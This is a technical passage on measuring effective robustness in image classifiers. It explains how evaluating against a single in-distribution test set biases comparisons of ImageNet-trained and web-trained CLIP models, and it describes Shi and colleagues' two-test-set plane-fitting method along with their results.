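The gaps are a few percentage points. For each comparison, Shi and colleagues also fitted a single line through all the models, including some trained on mixtures of the two datasets. Relative to this line, with ImageNet as the ID test set, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 averages +1.69 points for the YFCC models and −1.23 for the ImageNet models. With CIFAR-10 as the ID test set, effective robustness on CIFAR-10.2 averages +3.91 for the ImageNet models and −1.65 for the CIFAR-10 models. Though small, the ImageNet-V2 values are about the same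 size as the gains from extra data in the 2020 comparison by Taori and colleagues.

### The reversal as omitted-variable bias

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and differs between the groups being compared, the estimated difference between the groups includes that variable's effect. In a single-ID evaluation, the omitted variable is accuracy on the other training distribution.

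A simple model shows how this produces the reversal. Let x be a model's ImageNet accuracy and y its accuracy on a test set drawn from the web data, and suppose that OOD accuracy depends on both:

logit(OOD accuracy) = w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b.

The weights w_x and w_y and the intercept b are the same for all models, so by construction neither group has any robustness of its own. The groups differ only in where they do well. Suppose that each does better on the test set that matches its training data, by a fixed distance d on the logit scale:

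- ImageNet-trained models: logit(y) = logit(x) − d
- web-trained models: logit(y) = logit(x) + d

An evaluator who plots OOD accuracy against ImageNet accuracy alone never sees y. Substituting for logit(y) gives the lines that appear in the plot:

- ImageNet-trained models: logit(OOD accuracy) = (w_x + w_y) · logit(x) + b − w_y · d
- web-trained models: logit(OOD accuracy) = (w_x + w_y) · logit(x) + b + w_y · d

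The lines are parallel, and the web-trained models lead by 2 · w_y · d. For a plot against web accuracy, the evaluator substitutes for logit(x) instead:

- ImageNet-trained models: logit(OOD accuracy) = (w_x + w_y) · logit(y) + b + w_x · d
- web-trained models: logit(OOD accuracy) = (w_x + w_y) · logit(y) + b − w_x · d

Now the web-trained models trail by 2 · w_x · d.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Let w_x = w_y = 0.5, b = −0.5 and d = ln 3, which means that a model's odds of a correct answer are three times as high on its own kind of data as on the other kind. Take an ImageNet-trained model with 75% ImageNet accuracy and 50% web accuracy, and a web-trained model with 50% and 75%. The logit of 0.75 is ln 3, or 1.099, and the logit of 0.5 is zero, so for both models

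logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.5 × 1.099 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.049,

which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 51.2%.

Suppose an evaluator uses ImageNet as the only ID test set. The web-trained model scores 50% on it. For that score, the line for the ImageNet-trained models predicts an accuracy under shift of 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.099 = −1.049 on the logit scale, or 25.9%. The web-trained model's actual accuracy under shift is 51.2%, so it appears to have an effective robustness of 51.2 − 25.9 = +25.3 points. An evaluator who uses the web test set, with the web-trained models as the baseline, finds the same +25.3 points for the ImageNet-trained model.

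| Invented model | ImageNet accuracy | Web accuracy | OOD accuracy | Distance from the ImageNet-trained line, by ImageNet accuracy | Distance from the web-trained line, by web accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-trained | 75% | 50% | 51.2% | 0 | +25.3 points |
| Web-trained | 50% | 75% | 51.2% | +25.3 points | 0 |

The 25.3 points come from comparing models that have the same ImageNet accuracy but very different web accuracy, which also counts towards OOD accuracy. At 50% ImageNet accuracy, an ImageNet-trained model has 25% web accuracy, while the web-trained model has 75%.

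The reversal occurs even if the evaluator keeps the ImageNet-trained models as the baseline and replaces only the ID test set. The web-trained model's score then changes from +25.3 to −24.7 points. An ImageNet-trained model with 75% web accuracy would have 90% ImageNet accuracy, and the equation gives it 75.9% OOD accuracy.

### When the bias is zero, and what affects its size

If d is zero, both groups have the same web accuracy at any given ImageNet accuracy, and a plot against either accuracy is correct. A plot is also unbiased if the accuracy it omits has no weight. If w_y = 0, the plot against ImageNet accuracy is correct, but the plot against web accuracy is still biased unless w_x is also zero.

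If the web test set is harder than the other ID test set by the same amount for all models on the logit scale, both lines move sideways together and the gap between them stays the same. Wrong labels in the YFCC test set can't produce the reversal if they lower every model's accuracy equally on that scale, but they could enlarge it if they favour one group of models. The labels come from Flickr users' tags, and a CLIP model trained on text from the same users may have learned some of their habits.

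Keeping d constant is a simplification, because it makes the lines parallel. The lines that Shi and colleagues fitted against ImageNet accuracy cross at very low accuracies, so the real difference between the groups must vary with accuracy.

The order can reverse even when one group is more robust than the other. Suppose the web-trained models also have a real advantage of g logits over ImageNet-trained models that match them on both test sets. They then lead by 2 · w_y · d + g in the plot against ImageNet accuracy and trail by 2 · w_x · d − g in the plot against web accuracy. With the invented numbers, the order reverses for any g between −1.1 and +1.1. That range includes a real gain of 0.5 logits, which is about 12 percentage points near 50% accuracy. The two plots therefore bound g only loosely, and an evaluator has to account for both accuracies at once to find its value.

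For the same reason, the ImageNet-R results have more than one explanation. The YFCC models lead when results are plotted against ImageNet accuracy, but the two groups are about level when results are plotted against YFCC accuracy. This could be because w_x is close to zero, so that ImageNet accuracy adds little to predicting accuracy on paintings and toys once YFCC accuracy is known, or because the YFCC models have a real advantage that happens to cancel the bias.

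### What this means for the earlier CLIP results

Radford and colleagues matched CLIP with a ResNet-101 by accuracy on ImageNet, which represents the ResNet's training data but not CLIP's. If the ResNet would do worse than CLIP on images like those CLIP was trained on, part of CLIP's lead under distribution shift is bias from matching the models on ImageNet alone. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much of the lead is bias, because that requires a test set drawn from CLIP's training data, which OpenAI has not released.

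Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution determines CLIP's effective robustness almost entirely. The derivation predicts the pattern they found even if g is zero. A new source of images changes d, which moves the models to a different line. Training on a random subset of the same source lowers both accuracies but should leave d roughly unchanged. Replacing captions with class labels on the same kind of images should also change d little. Their experiments are good evidence that the training distribution lifts CLIP above the line of the ImageNet-trained models, but experiments with ImageNet as the only ID test set cannot show whether that lift is robustness.

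The same explanation fits fine-tuning. Further training a web-trained model on ImageNet should raise its ImageNet accuracy more than its web accuracy, which brings it closer to the ImageNet-trained models and shrinks its lift. Andreassen and colleagues observed such a decline during fine-tuning and described it as a loss of effective robustness.

A single test set can also miss a skill narrower than general accuracy on web images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compared CLIP models trained on two splits, LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the LAION-Natural model's results were much closer to those of an ImageNet-trained model than the LAION-Rendition model's were. The choice of split made little difference on natural images.

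Some later research has kept ImageNet as the only ID test set while acknowledging the problem. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) searched the internals of 16 CLIP models for properties that distinguish robust models from others. They noted that no model is significantly more robust than the rest when YFCC replaces ImageNet as the ID test set, so they limited their analysis to shifts from ImageNet, where CLIP's lead is clear.

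Crabbé and colleagues found that many of the robust models have outlier features, a few numbers in the image vector that are far larger than average. They measured this with kurtosis, a statistic that is about 3 for normally distributed values and rises when a few values are extreme. Kurtosis was well above 3 in many of the robust CLIP models, fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and was about 3 both in standard ImageNet classifiers and in CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions. They present outlier features as an indicator of robustness to ImageNet shifts. But all the models they class as robust were trained on web collections, while all those they class as non-robust were trained on ImageNet's images. They would have found the same result if outlier features were a sign of training on web images and had nothing to do with robustness.

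### Pretrained and zero-shot models in the 2021 study

Miller and colleagues had already run into this problem in *Accuracy on the Line*. "In-distribution" (ID) has a clear meaning for a model trained on one dataset, but it becomes ambiguous when the model has also trained on a second. They chose to use the term for the training distribution of the task at hand. The CIFAR-10 test set therefore counts as ID for an ImageNet network that they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and even for one that never trained on CIFAR-10.

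They tested networks trained on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10 by matching the two datasets' classes by hand. For example, ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, while CIFAR-10 has a single dog class. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, let each ImageNet network choose only among the matching classes, and converted its answer to a CIFAR-10 class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, these zero-shot networks formed their own line, above that of the CIFAR-10-trained models and closer to the diagonal.

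Miller and colleagues had expected something like this. A network trained on neither distribution gets no advantage from its training on CIFAR-10 over its replication, so part of the usual drop must come from training on CIFAR-10. The new line still lies below the diagonal. They attribute this remaining drop to CIFAR-10.2 being harder for current methods, although people do about equally well on both test sets.

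Shi and colleagues repeat this result in their comparison of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, and add the second plot. The ImageNet models again do better on CIFAR-10.2 than CIFAR-10 models at the same CIFAR-10 accuracy, but they do worse than CIFAR-10 models at the same ImageNet accuracy. Not training on CIFAR-10 removes a bias towards it, as Miller and colleagues argue, but it also lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy, which is the only accuracy the baseline function uses to make its prediction.

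Zero-shot models do not all fall on the same line. Two CLIP models, which also had not trained on CIFAR-10's training set, lay only slightly above the line of the CIFAR-10-trained models and below the zero-shot ImageNet networks. Miller and colleagues also trained networks to recognize CIFAR-10's ten classes using only the ImageNet pictures in CINIC-10, so both test sets were OOD for these networks. They were more accurate than the zero-shot ImageNet networks but seemed to lie nearer to the line of the CIFAR-10-trained models.

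Fine-tuning ImageNet networks on the task's own training data raised both ID and OOD accuracy on all three tasks they studied in detail, but the effect on the line depended on the task:

- On CIFAR-10 and on the satellite images of FMoW, the fine-tuned networks stayed on the line of the networks trained from scratch.
- On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, they followed a different line. Its position also depended on weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small. Networks with some weight decay lay above the line of those without it, yet the networks with the best ID and OOD scores used none.

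Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet shows objects from more camera angles than the iWildCam training set, and that this helps a network classify photographs from unfamiliar cameras. Satellite images are all taken from directly overhead, so the extra angles would help little on FMoW. With a new last layer fitted to the task, CLIP lay above the line on CIFAR-10 but not clearly off it on FMoW. The researchers offer a similar explanation for this, that the web probably has far more pictures of animals and vehicles than of land seen from above.

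In the derivation's terms, accuracy on the pretraining data would have almost no weight for satellite images, so leaving it out does no harm. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to explain this way. The zero-shot results suggest that skill with ImageNet pictures helps on CIFAR-10.2, so a fine-tuned network that still had this skill should lie above the line. Fine-tuning may have destroyed much of the skill, or left the network less able to use it to sort pictures into CIFAR-10's ten classes. If neither happened, a single equation with fixed weights does not hold for fine-tuned networks.

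## How to control for accuracy on several test sets

To avoid the bias of a single ID test set, Shi and colleagues use a model's accuracies on two ID test sets as inputs to the baseline function. Their multi-ID evaluation needs one ID test set for each training distribution, so comparing ImageNet-trained and YFCC-trained models requires both an ImageNet test set and a YFCC test set.

### Fitting a plane instead of a line

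Each model now has three accuracies and becomes a point in a three-dimensional plot. On the logit scale, the points in Shi and colleagues' comparisons lie close to a plane, which serves as the baseline function:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b).

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the procedure:

1. Choose two training sets and prepare a labelled test set from each, leaving out all images that the models will train on.
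2. Train a varied collection of models on each training set alone and on mixtures of the two.
3. Restrict all test sets to the classes they share, then measure every model's accuracy on both ID test sets and on the OOD test set.
4. Convert the accuracies to logits. Find the w_x, w_y and b that minimise the sum, over all the models, of [logit(OOD accuracy) − w_x · logit(x) − w_y · logit(y) − b]². This is an ordinary least-squares regression.
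5. For a model f, subtract the predicted OOD accuracy from the actual one: ρ(f) = acc_ood(f) − β(acc_1(f), acc_2(f)).

Each combination of an OOD test set and a pair of training sets needs its own plane, so a score from the ImageNet–YFCC plane is not directly comparable with one from the ImageNet–LAION plane.

For the invented models of the previous section, w_x = w_y = 0.5 and b = −0.5. The ImageNet-trained model (75% on ImageNet, 50% on web images) and the web-trained model (50% and 75%) both have predicted and actual OOD accuracies of 51.2%, so ρ is zero for both. A single-ID evaluation gave one or the other +25.3 points, depending on which test set was used as ID. A third model with 75% on both test sets has a predicted OOD accuracy of 64.5%. If its actual OOD accuracy is 68%, its effective robustness is +3.5 points.

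Shi and colleagues fit the plane to all groups of models at once, not only to ordinary ImageNet-trained models, so that it does not favour one training set. Least squares with an intercept makes the fitted models' errors average exactly zero on the logit scale, so the collection as a whole cannot come out as robust or fragile. Only differences between groups or individual models are informative.

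### R² and mean absolute error

R² and mean absolute error (MAE) measure how well the plane fits. Shi and colleagues take a high R² to mean that the models have similar effective robustness, since the plane explains most of the variation. MAE is the average distance between actual and predicted OOD accuracy, in percentage points.

Neither R² nor MAE is enough alone. R² is 0.945 for ImageNet and YFCC models on ImageNet-Sketch, and 0.982 for ImageNet and LAION models on ImageNet-R. The MAE is almost the same, at 1.31 and 1.32 points, so the higher R² probably reflects a wider spread of accuracies rather than better predictions. R² can also be high when a small group of models differs from the rest. Only 13 of the 103 models in the YFCC comparison were trained on YFCC alone. If all 13 lay two points above the plane, R² would barely change, but the average ρ of each group would show the difference.

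### Making a labelled test set from web data

Shi and colleagues built the LAION test set the same way as the YFCC one, except that they searched the whole caption for class names because LAION has no tags. In both collections, they kept an image only if its text matched exactly one class.

| Training data | Text searched | Classes in the test set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC-15M | Tags | 451 | 22,550 |
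| LAION-15M | Whole caption | 408 | 20,400 |

Holding out 50 images only from classes with at least 100 images leaves at least 50 images per class for training. The 100-image minimum probably also excludes many classes. When Fang and colleagues labelled YFCC-15M from titles and descriptions, they found images for 953 ImageNet classes, with between 1 and 280,351 images per class. After class subsampling, a multi-ID evaluation therefore covers mainly objects that people often photograph and name.

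These test sets are not random samples of the training data. Taking 50 images per class gives rare and common classes equal weight, which matches ImageNet's validation set but not the web. The search also misses images whose text names no class. Even among the ImageNet photographs whose Flickr text Fang and colleagues recovered, only 74% had the class name in their tags. CLIP also learns from the many YFCC images without a usable label, such as a street scene captioned "our last evening in Lisbon", but the test set contains no images like these.

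Some labels are wrong because a word has several meanings. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, searched the captions of all 400 million LAION-400M pairs for ImageNet class names and their synonyms, and found at least one in about 21 million captions. One synonym for the class "cougar" is "puma", which on the web usually means the sportswear brand. Shirali and Hardt therefore required each caption to be similar to the dictionary definition of the class, as measured by CLIP's text network. They also removed images with several labels, images flagged as unsafe and images with the class name printed in them. This left 822,000 images in 915 classes, about 4% of the initial matches.

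Shirali and Hardt chose a strict threshold, so many of the discarded images probably had correct labels. But Shi and colleagues describe no check on a word's meaning beyond requiring a single matching class, so a picture of a Puma running shoe could be labelled a cougar. They acknowledge that human labelling could give a better test set but argue that the automatic labels already produce reasonable results.

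Wrong labels lower the logit of a model's accuracy more when the model is more accurate. They would do no harm if the drop were the same for every model. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and no model ever matches them. A model that is right on 50% of the correctly labelled images then scores 40%, a drop of 0.41 on the logit scale, while one that is right on 90% scores 72%, a drop of 1.25. A plane fitted to weaker models would then predict too low an OOD accuracy for a very strong model and overstate that model's effective robustness.

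Selecting images by caption also has the advantage of preserving more of the source's variety. ImageNet's annotators looked at each picture before accepting it, which favours pictures that look typical of their class. A short caption gives much less information about the picture. In almost two thirds of the classes, Shirali and Hardt found significantly more varied images in their LAION dataset than in ImageNet. ImageNet-trained models were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the LAION dataset than on ImageNet. They still lost 7 to 10 points on a version with only the 50 images per class whose captions matched best, the same number per class as in Shi and colleagues' test sets. CLIP's accuracy differed by only about 2 points between ImageNet and the LAION dataset, though CLIP's own text network had helped to choose the LAION images.

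### Models trained on parts and mixtures of the data

A plane fitted to a few similar models would be useless, because many planes would pass close to the same cluster of points. Shi and colleagues used random subsets containing 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of a dataset, which helps to avoid this problem. They excluded CLIP models with an ImageNet accuracy below 5%.

They also trained models on mixtures of a share λ of one dataset and a share 1 − λ of the other. For example, λ = 0.25 means a quarter of the first dataset and three quarters of the second.

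| Datasets compared | Models trained on the first only | On the second only | On mixtures | Values of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet | 21 | 89 | 38 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.99, 0.995 |
| ImageNet, YFCC | 36 | 13 | 54 | 0.01, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 |
| ImageNet, LAION | 37 | 14 | 56 | 0.01, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 |

Models trained on mixtures of datasets matter because training on subsets of a single dataset mostly moves a model along its group's line. With only two groups on parallel lines, a real advantage for the web-trained models can't be distinguished from a larger weight on web accuracy. Suppose again that, in the invented example, every ImageNet-trained model has a web logit ln 3 lower than its ImageNet logit, and every web-trained model has one ln 3 higher. Suppose also that the web-trained models have a real advantage of 0.5 logits on the shifted images. A plane with w_x =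 0.272, w_y = 0.728 and b = −0.25 still fits all the accuracies exactly, so every model has an effective robustness of zero.

Models trained on mixtures fill the space between the two groups. If a small amount of web data brought the whole advantage, their points would lie visibly off the fitted plane. But if the advantage grew gradually with web accuracy, it would still look like a larger w_y. This is realistic, since Nguyen and colleagues saw models move smoothly from one source's line to the other's as the proportions of a mixture changed.

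Shi and colleagues tested the role of the mixtures by refitting the plane without them. The table shows the MAE, in percentage points, for the models trained on mixtures.

| OOD test set | ImageNet + YFCC, left out of the fit | Included | ImageNet + LAION, left out of the fit | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 1.19 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.98 | 0.94 | 2.62 | 2.03 |
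| ObjectNet | 1.73 | 0.95 | 2.91 | 1.47 |

They describe the differences as not large. That is fair for most rows, but the error on ObjectNet nearly doubles. The results without the mixtures are still good evidence for the plane. A plane fitted to 49 models trained on ImageNet or YFCC alone predicts the ImageNet-V2 accuracy of 54 other models with an average error of 0.7 points.

### Testing the plane on other models

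Adding a predictor to a least-squares regression, even random noise, never increases the squared error on the fitted models, so some improvement over the line is automatic. With 103 models, though, a useless predictor would remove only about 1% of the remaining squared error on average. Adding YFCC accuracy removed about 90% of it on ImageNet-V2, where R² rose from 0.990 to 0.999, and about 24% on ImageNet-Sketch, where R² rose from 0.928 to 0.945. Chance alone is unlikely to explain either gain, although the models provide less evidence than 103 independent ones would, because many share an architecture and overlapping training data.

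Predicting the accuracy of models that were not used in the fit is a stricter test. Shi and colleagues downloaded CLIP models from OpenCLIP, a public collection, and both CLIP and SLIP models from Mu and colleagues. SLIP combines CLIP training with SimCLR. Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned some of their own CLIP models on ImageNet, with and without the weight averaging of WiSE-FT. The table gives the MAE in percentage points, averaged over the same four OOD test sets, for predictions from ImageNet accuracy alone and from both ID accuracies.

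| Models outside the fit | YFCC, one ID test set | YFCC, two | LAION, one ID test set | LAION, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 5.98 | 1.77 | 22.59 | 2.63 |
| CLIP, from Mu and colleagues | 5.57 | 2.09 | – | – |
| SLIP | 10.56 | 3.67 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 2.44 | 2.23 | 3.57 | 3.27 |
| Fine-tuned, with WiSE-FT | 3.30 | 2.13 | 8.32 | 5.02 |

On average, using the second test set reduces the error most for models that never trained on ImageNet's labels, and only slightly for models that had ordinary fine-tuning. Across 32 combinations of model type, training data and test set, the error fell in 27, stayed the same in one and rose in four. Three of the increases were on ImageNet-Sketch, where the error for Mu and colleagues' CLIP models rose from 1.5 to 4.2 points.

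Another problem is that the downloaded models had presumably seen many of the web test images during training. Shi and colleagues excluded these images from their own training data, but other groups had trained the downloaded models on YFCC-15M or on LAION-400M, from which LAION-15M is a random sample. This exposure would inflate the models' web accuracy, which would raise their predicted OOD accuracy and lower their effective robustness. The size of this effect is unknown.

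### What the method requires

The evaluator must know what data each model was trained on and be able to draw a test set from that data. Shi and colleagues state that the method does not directly apply to models with private training data, and their comparisons include openly trained CLIP models but not OpenAI's original ones. An evaluator could use a LAION test set in place of OpenAI's data. But if OpenAI's models did worse on LAION images than on images like those they were trained on, the predicted accuracy under distribution shift would be too low, and part of the old bias would return.

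Shi and colleagues find it unclear which distribution counts as in-distribution for models trained with some methods, such as SLIP, which alters images, and WiSE-FT, which averages weights, even when the training data is public. They therefore draw no firm conclusion about the robustness of these models.

The method also assumes that the ID test sets are closer to each other than to the OOD test set. Shi and colleagues consider this reasonable for ImageNet, YFCC and LAION compared with the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. The assumption is harder to defend for ImageNet-V2, whose makers tried to replicate ImageNet. ImageNet-trained models lose about as much accuracy on Shirali and Hardt's LAION images as on ImageNet-V2, so a LAION test set is not obviously closer to ImageNet than ImageNet-V2 is. The assumption is also doubtful for LAION and drawings, because LAION itself contains renditions. *In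 Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* separates these from LAION's natural images and compares CLIP models trained on each split. Shi and colleagues have not examined how differences between the ID test sets affect the results.

The plane also depends on a good linear fit within each group. Shi and colleagues leave out ImageNet-A because its trend is not linear, and they suggest using the method only where the fit quality passes a threshold, though they do not propose a value.

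For models that share one training set, they recommend keeping the single-ID evaluation and using the plane as a supplement. They compared the rankings from the two methods with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. In the comparison with YFCC, τ was 0.81 for ImageNet-trained models on ObjectNet. For LAION-trained models on ImageNet-V2, it was −0.49. Those LAION-trained models all lie very close to the plane, so small errors can easily change their order.

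### More than two training sets

In principle, the baseline function extends to k training sets with one weight for each:

logit(OOD accuracy) ≈ w_1 · logit(acc_1) + … + w_k · logit(acc_k) + b.

Each new dataset adds only one number to estimate, so most of the work is training the models. Shi and colleagues used between 103 and 148 models for each pair of datasets, and left more efficient ways of handling more datasets to future work. Four datasets form six pairs, so training about 55 models on mixtures of each pair would take about 330 training runs. Each added test set can also reduce the number of classes that all the test sets share.

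*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026), which studies other benchmarks, gives a rough idea of how many models such a regression needs. It predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on 13 or 14 others, using ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. The error on models outside the fit fell as the number of fitted models grew, but improved very little beyond 64. However, the study used existing models, not ones trained specifically to separate the effects of different datasets. It checked its results by repeating the fit on 30 random splits of the models, which would take little extra compute in a multi-ID evaluation too.

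Later studies have mostly kept one reference test set, as Wang and colleagues did. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024), for example, compares pretrained models with a line fitted to models trained from scratch on a single reference dataset.

In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) discuss the two-dataset design but use relative robustness for their main comparison. They fine-tune a model on one shifted dataset, such as ImageNet-R, and average the change in its accuracy on the others. This needs no test set from the pretraining data, so it works even for OpenAI's CLIP. Models pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-text pairs, started with the highest average accuracy. After fine-tuning on small datasets, they lost more accuracy than models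 pretrained on smaller collections and ended up less accurate. Relative robustness measures how well robustness survives fine-tuning, but not whether a model was more accurate on shifted images than expected from its ID accuracies.

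## What changes when both training distributions are controlled for

Shi and colleagues applied the two-test-set baseline to three pairs of training sets. For each pair, this removed most or all of the difference in effective robustness between the two groups of models.

The tables below give each group's average effective robustness in percentage points, followed by the standard deviation among its models. This standard deviation does not measure the uncertainty of the average, which Shi and colleagues do not report.

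### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models

The first comparison has 148 models. Its single-ID scores use CIFAR-10 as the ID test set, and its multi-ID scores use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet together.

| OOD test set | CIFAR-10 models, single-ID | CIFAR-10 models, multi-ID | ImageNet models, single-ID | ImageNet models, multi-ID | Mixtures, single-ID | Mixtures, multi-ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | −1.68 ± 0.92 | −1.43 ± 0.92 | +1.05 ± 1.27 | +0.10 ± 1.12 | +0.02 ± 1.10 | +0.19 ± 1.01 |
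| CIFAR-10.2 | −1.65 ± 0.70 | −0.76 ± 0.77 | +3.91 ± 2.20 | +0.56 ± 1.27 | −0.64 ± 1.79 | +0.03 ± 1.29 |
| CINIC-10 | −0.96 ± 1.43 | −0.08 ± 1.52 | +2.77 ± 1.25 | −0.52 ± 0.98 | −0.10 ± 2.81 | +0.63 ± 2.10 |
| Average | −1.43 ± 0.53 | −0.76 ± 0.63 | +2.58 ± 1.32 | +0.04 ± 0.67 | −0.24 ± 1.58 | +0.28 ± 1.04 |

When both training distributions are controlled for, the ImageNet models' average effective robustness falls from 2.58 points to 0.04. Because all the models share one baseline, the gap between the two groups is more informative than either group's average. The ImageNet models' lead over the CIFAR-10 models shrinks from 4.0 points to 0.8, and on CINIC-10 the CIFAR-10 models are slightly ahead.

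On CIFAR-10.1, however, 1.5 of the original 2.7 points remain. The test set has only 2,000 images, so 1.5 points is about 30 images at most. All the models are tested on the same images, so a few dozen that happen to be easier for one group of models would raise that whole group's average.

The published table lists 89 ImageNet models and 38 trained on mixtures, but these two counts are probably swapped. If 89 of the 148 models were ImageNet models, which averaged +3.91 on CIFAR-10.2, the mean absolute error (MAE) over all the models would be at least 2.7 points, but Shi and colleagues report 2.22. With 38 ImageNet models, the minimum is 1.6. Their rank correlation of 0.4907 for the ImageNet models on CINIC-10 is also possible with 38 models but not with 89. The group averages are the same either way.

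### ImageNet and web-trained models

The YFCC comparison has 103 models, of which 36 were trained on ImageNet, 13 on YFCC and 54 on mixtures. The single-ID scores use ImageNet as the ID test set.

| OOD test set | ImageNet models, single-ID | ImageNet models, multi-ID | YFCC models, single-ID | YFCC models, multi-ID | Mixtures, single-ID | Mixtures, multi-ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | −1.23 ± 0.46 | −0.19 ± 0.50 | +1.69 ± 1.84 | −0.16 ± 0.57 | +0.70 ± 1.75 | +0.13 ± 0.79 |
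| ImageNet-R | −2.80 ± 1.34 | −0.41 ± 1.83 | +3.44 ± 3.25 | +1.07 ± 1.17 | +1.31 ± 2.75 | +0.16 ± 1.76 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −1.25 ± 1.90 | +0.14 ± 2.57 | +1.90 ± 2.25 | +0.89 ± 1.29 | +0.69 ± 1.89 | +0.21 ± 1.52 |
| ObjectNet | −0.99 ± 4.23 | +0.74 ± 4.14 | +3.32 ± 2.55 | +1.27 ± 0.85 | +0.21 ± 1.98 | −0.60 ± 1.01 |
| Average | −1.57 ± 1.20 | +0.07 ± 1.68 | +2.59 ± 2.43 | +0.77 ± 0.85 | +0.73 ± 1.96 | −0.03 ± 1.06 |

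The LAION comparison has 107 models: 37 trained on ImageNet, 14 on LAION and 56 on mixtures.

| OOD test set | ImageNet models, single-ID | ImageNet models, multi-ID | LAION models, single-ID | LAION models, multi-ID | Mixtures, single-ID | Mixtures, multi-ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | −1.21 ± 0.56 | +0.05 ± 0.65 | +1.42 ± 1.73 | −0.03 ± 0.57 | +0.65 ± 1.43 | +0.07 ± 0.61 |
| ImageNet-R | −9.45 ± 2.79 | −0.54 ± 1.90 | +9.48 ± 8.84 | −0.65 ± 1.05 | +6.01 ± 8.43 | +0.56 ± 1.32 |
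| ImageNet-Sketch | −7.63 ± 3.40 | −0.72 ± 3.03 | +8.71 ± 7.15 | −1.10 ± 1.98 | +5.99 ± 7.39 | +1.04 ± 2.46 |
| ObjectNet | −1.90 ± 4.48 | +1.14 ± 4.18 | +4.24 ± 2.39 | +1.77 ± 1.20 | +0.63 ± 2.20 | −1.01 ± 1.44 |
| Average | −5.05 ± 2.21 | −0.02 ± 1.53 | +5.96 ± 4.96 | −0.00 ± 0.52 | +3.32 ± 4.63 | +0.16 ± 0.65 |

When both training distributions are controlled for, the web-trained models' average effective robustness falls from 2.59 points to 0.77 for YFCC and from 5.96 to zero for LAION. Their lead over the ImageNet models shrinks from 4.2 points to 0.7 for YFCC and from 11.0 to about zero for LAION.

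The single-ID leads agree with the results of Nguyen and colleagues, who also used ImageNet as the only ID test set. On ImageNet-V2, they found that models from all their web sources fell on one line, and here the YFCC and LAION models have similar leads of 2.9 and 2.6 points. On ImageNet-R, they found LAION far ahead of YFCC, and here the LAION lead is 18.9 points and the YFCC lead is 6.2. When the baseline also includes accuracy on web data, the LAION lead on ImageNet-R disappears and the YFCC lead falls to 1.5 points. This is the largest remaining lead for any web-trained group in the two tables, but it is smaller than the standard deviation among the ImageNet models.

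Positive and negative scores on the four test sets can cancel out to give an average of zero. The LAION models are 1.10 points below the plane on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.77 above it on ObjectNet. The ImageNet models deviate in the same direction on both test sets, and the two groups differ by at most 0.6 points.

On ObjectNet, the mixtures are about a point below the plane and both single-source groups are above it. On ImageNet-Sketch the positions are reversed, with the mixtures about a point above. The ObjectNet pattern also appears, more weakly, in the YFCC comparison. These deviations suggest that the true relationship is slightly curved and that a flat plane misses it by about a point in either direction. Differences of that size between groups therefore carry little information.

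The near-zero averages also don't rule out a real advantage that grows steadily with web accuracy, because the plane's weight on web accuracy would include it. The results show that web-trained models have no sizeable advantage beyond what their accuracy on the two ID test sets predicts, but not why accuracy on web images predicts accuracy on drawings so well.

### A line fitted to all the models

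The single-ID scores in these tables cannot be compared directly with those of earlier studies. Fang and colleagues fitted their line to ImageNet-trained models only, while Shi and colleagues fitted theirs to all the models in a comparison. ImageNet models would average about zero around a line fitted to them alone, but as a result of this difference they average between −0.99 and −9.45 here.

On ImageNet-R, the ImageNet models score −2.80 in the YFCC comparison and −9.45 in the LAION comparison. The two groups of ImageNet models differ in size by only one model, and ImageNet is the ID test set both times. Restricting the test sets to different shared classes may explain a little of the change, but most of it must come from the other models in the fit. The LAION models and the mixtures do much better on ImageNet-R, which raises the fitted line farther above the ImageNet models.

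Subtracting the ImageNet models' average shows roughly what the scores would be relative to a line fitted to ImageNet models alone, though that line could also have a different slope. The YFCC models' average rises from +2.6 to about +4.2 points, and the LAION models' average from +6.0 to about +11.0. The fall from 5.96 points to zero therefore understates how much the second test set changes a score computed in the usual way.

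### Where the fit improves

| Training sets | OOD test set | R², single-ID | R², multi-ID | MAE, single-ID | MAE, multi-ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 2.22 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet | CINIC-10 | 0.978 | 0.990 | 2.41 | 1.49 |
| ImageNet, YFCC | ImageNet-V2 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.44 | 0.54 |
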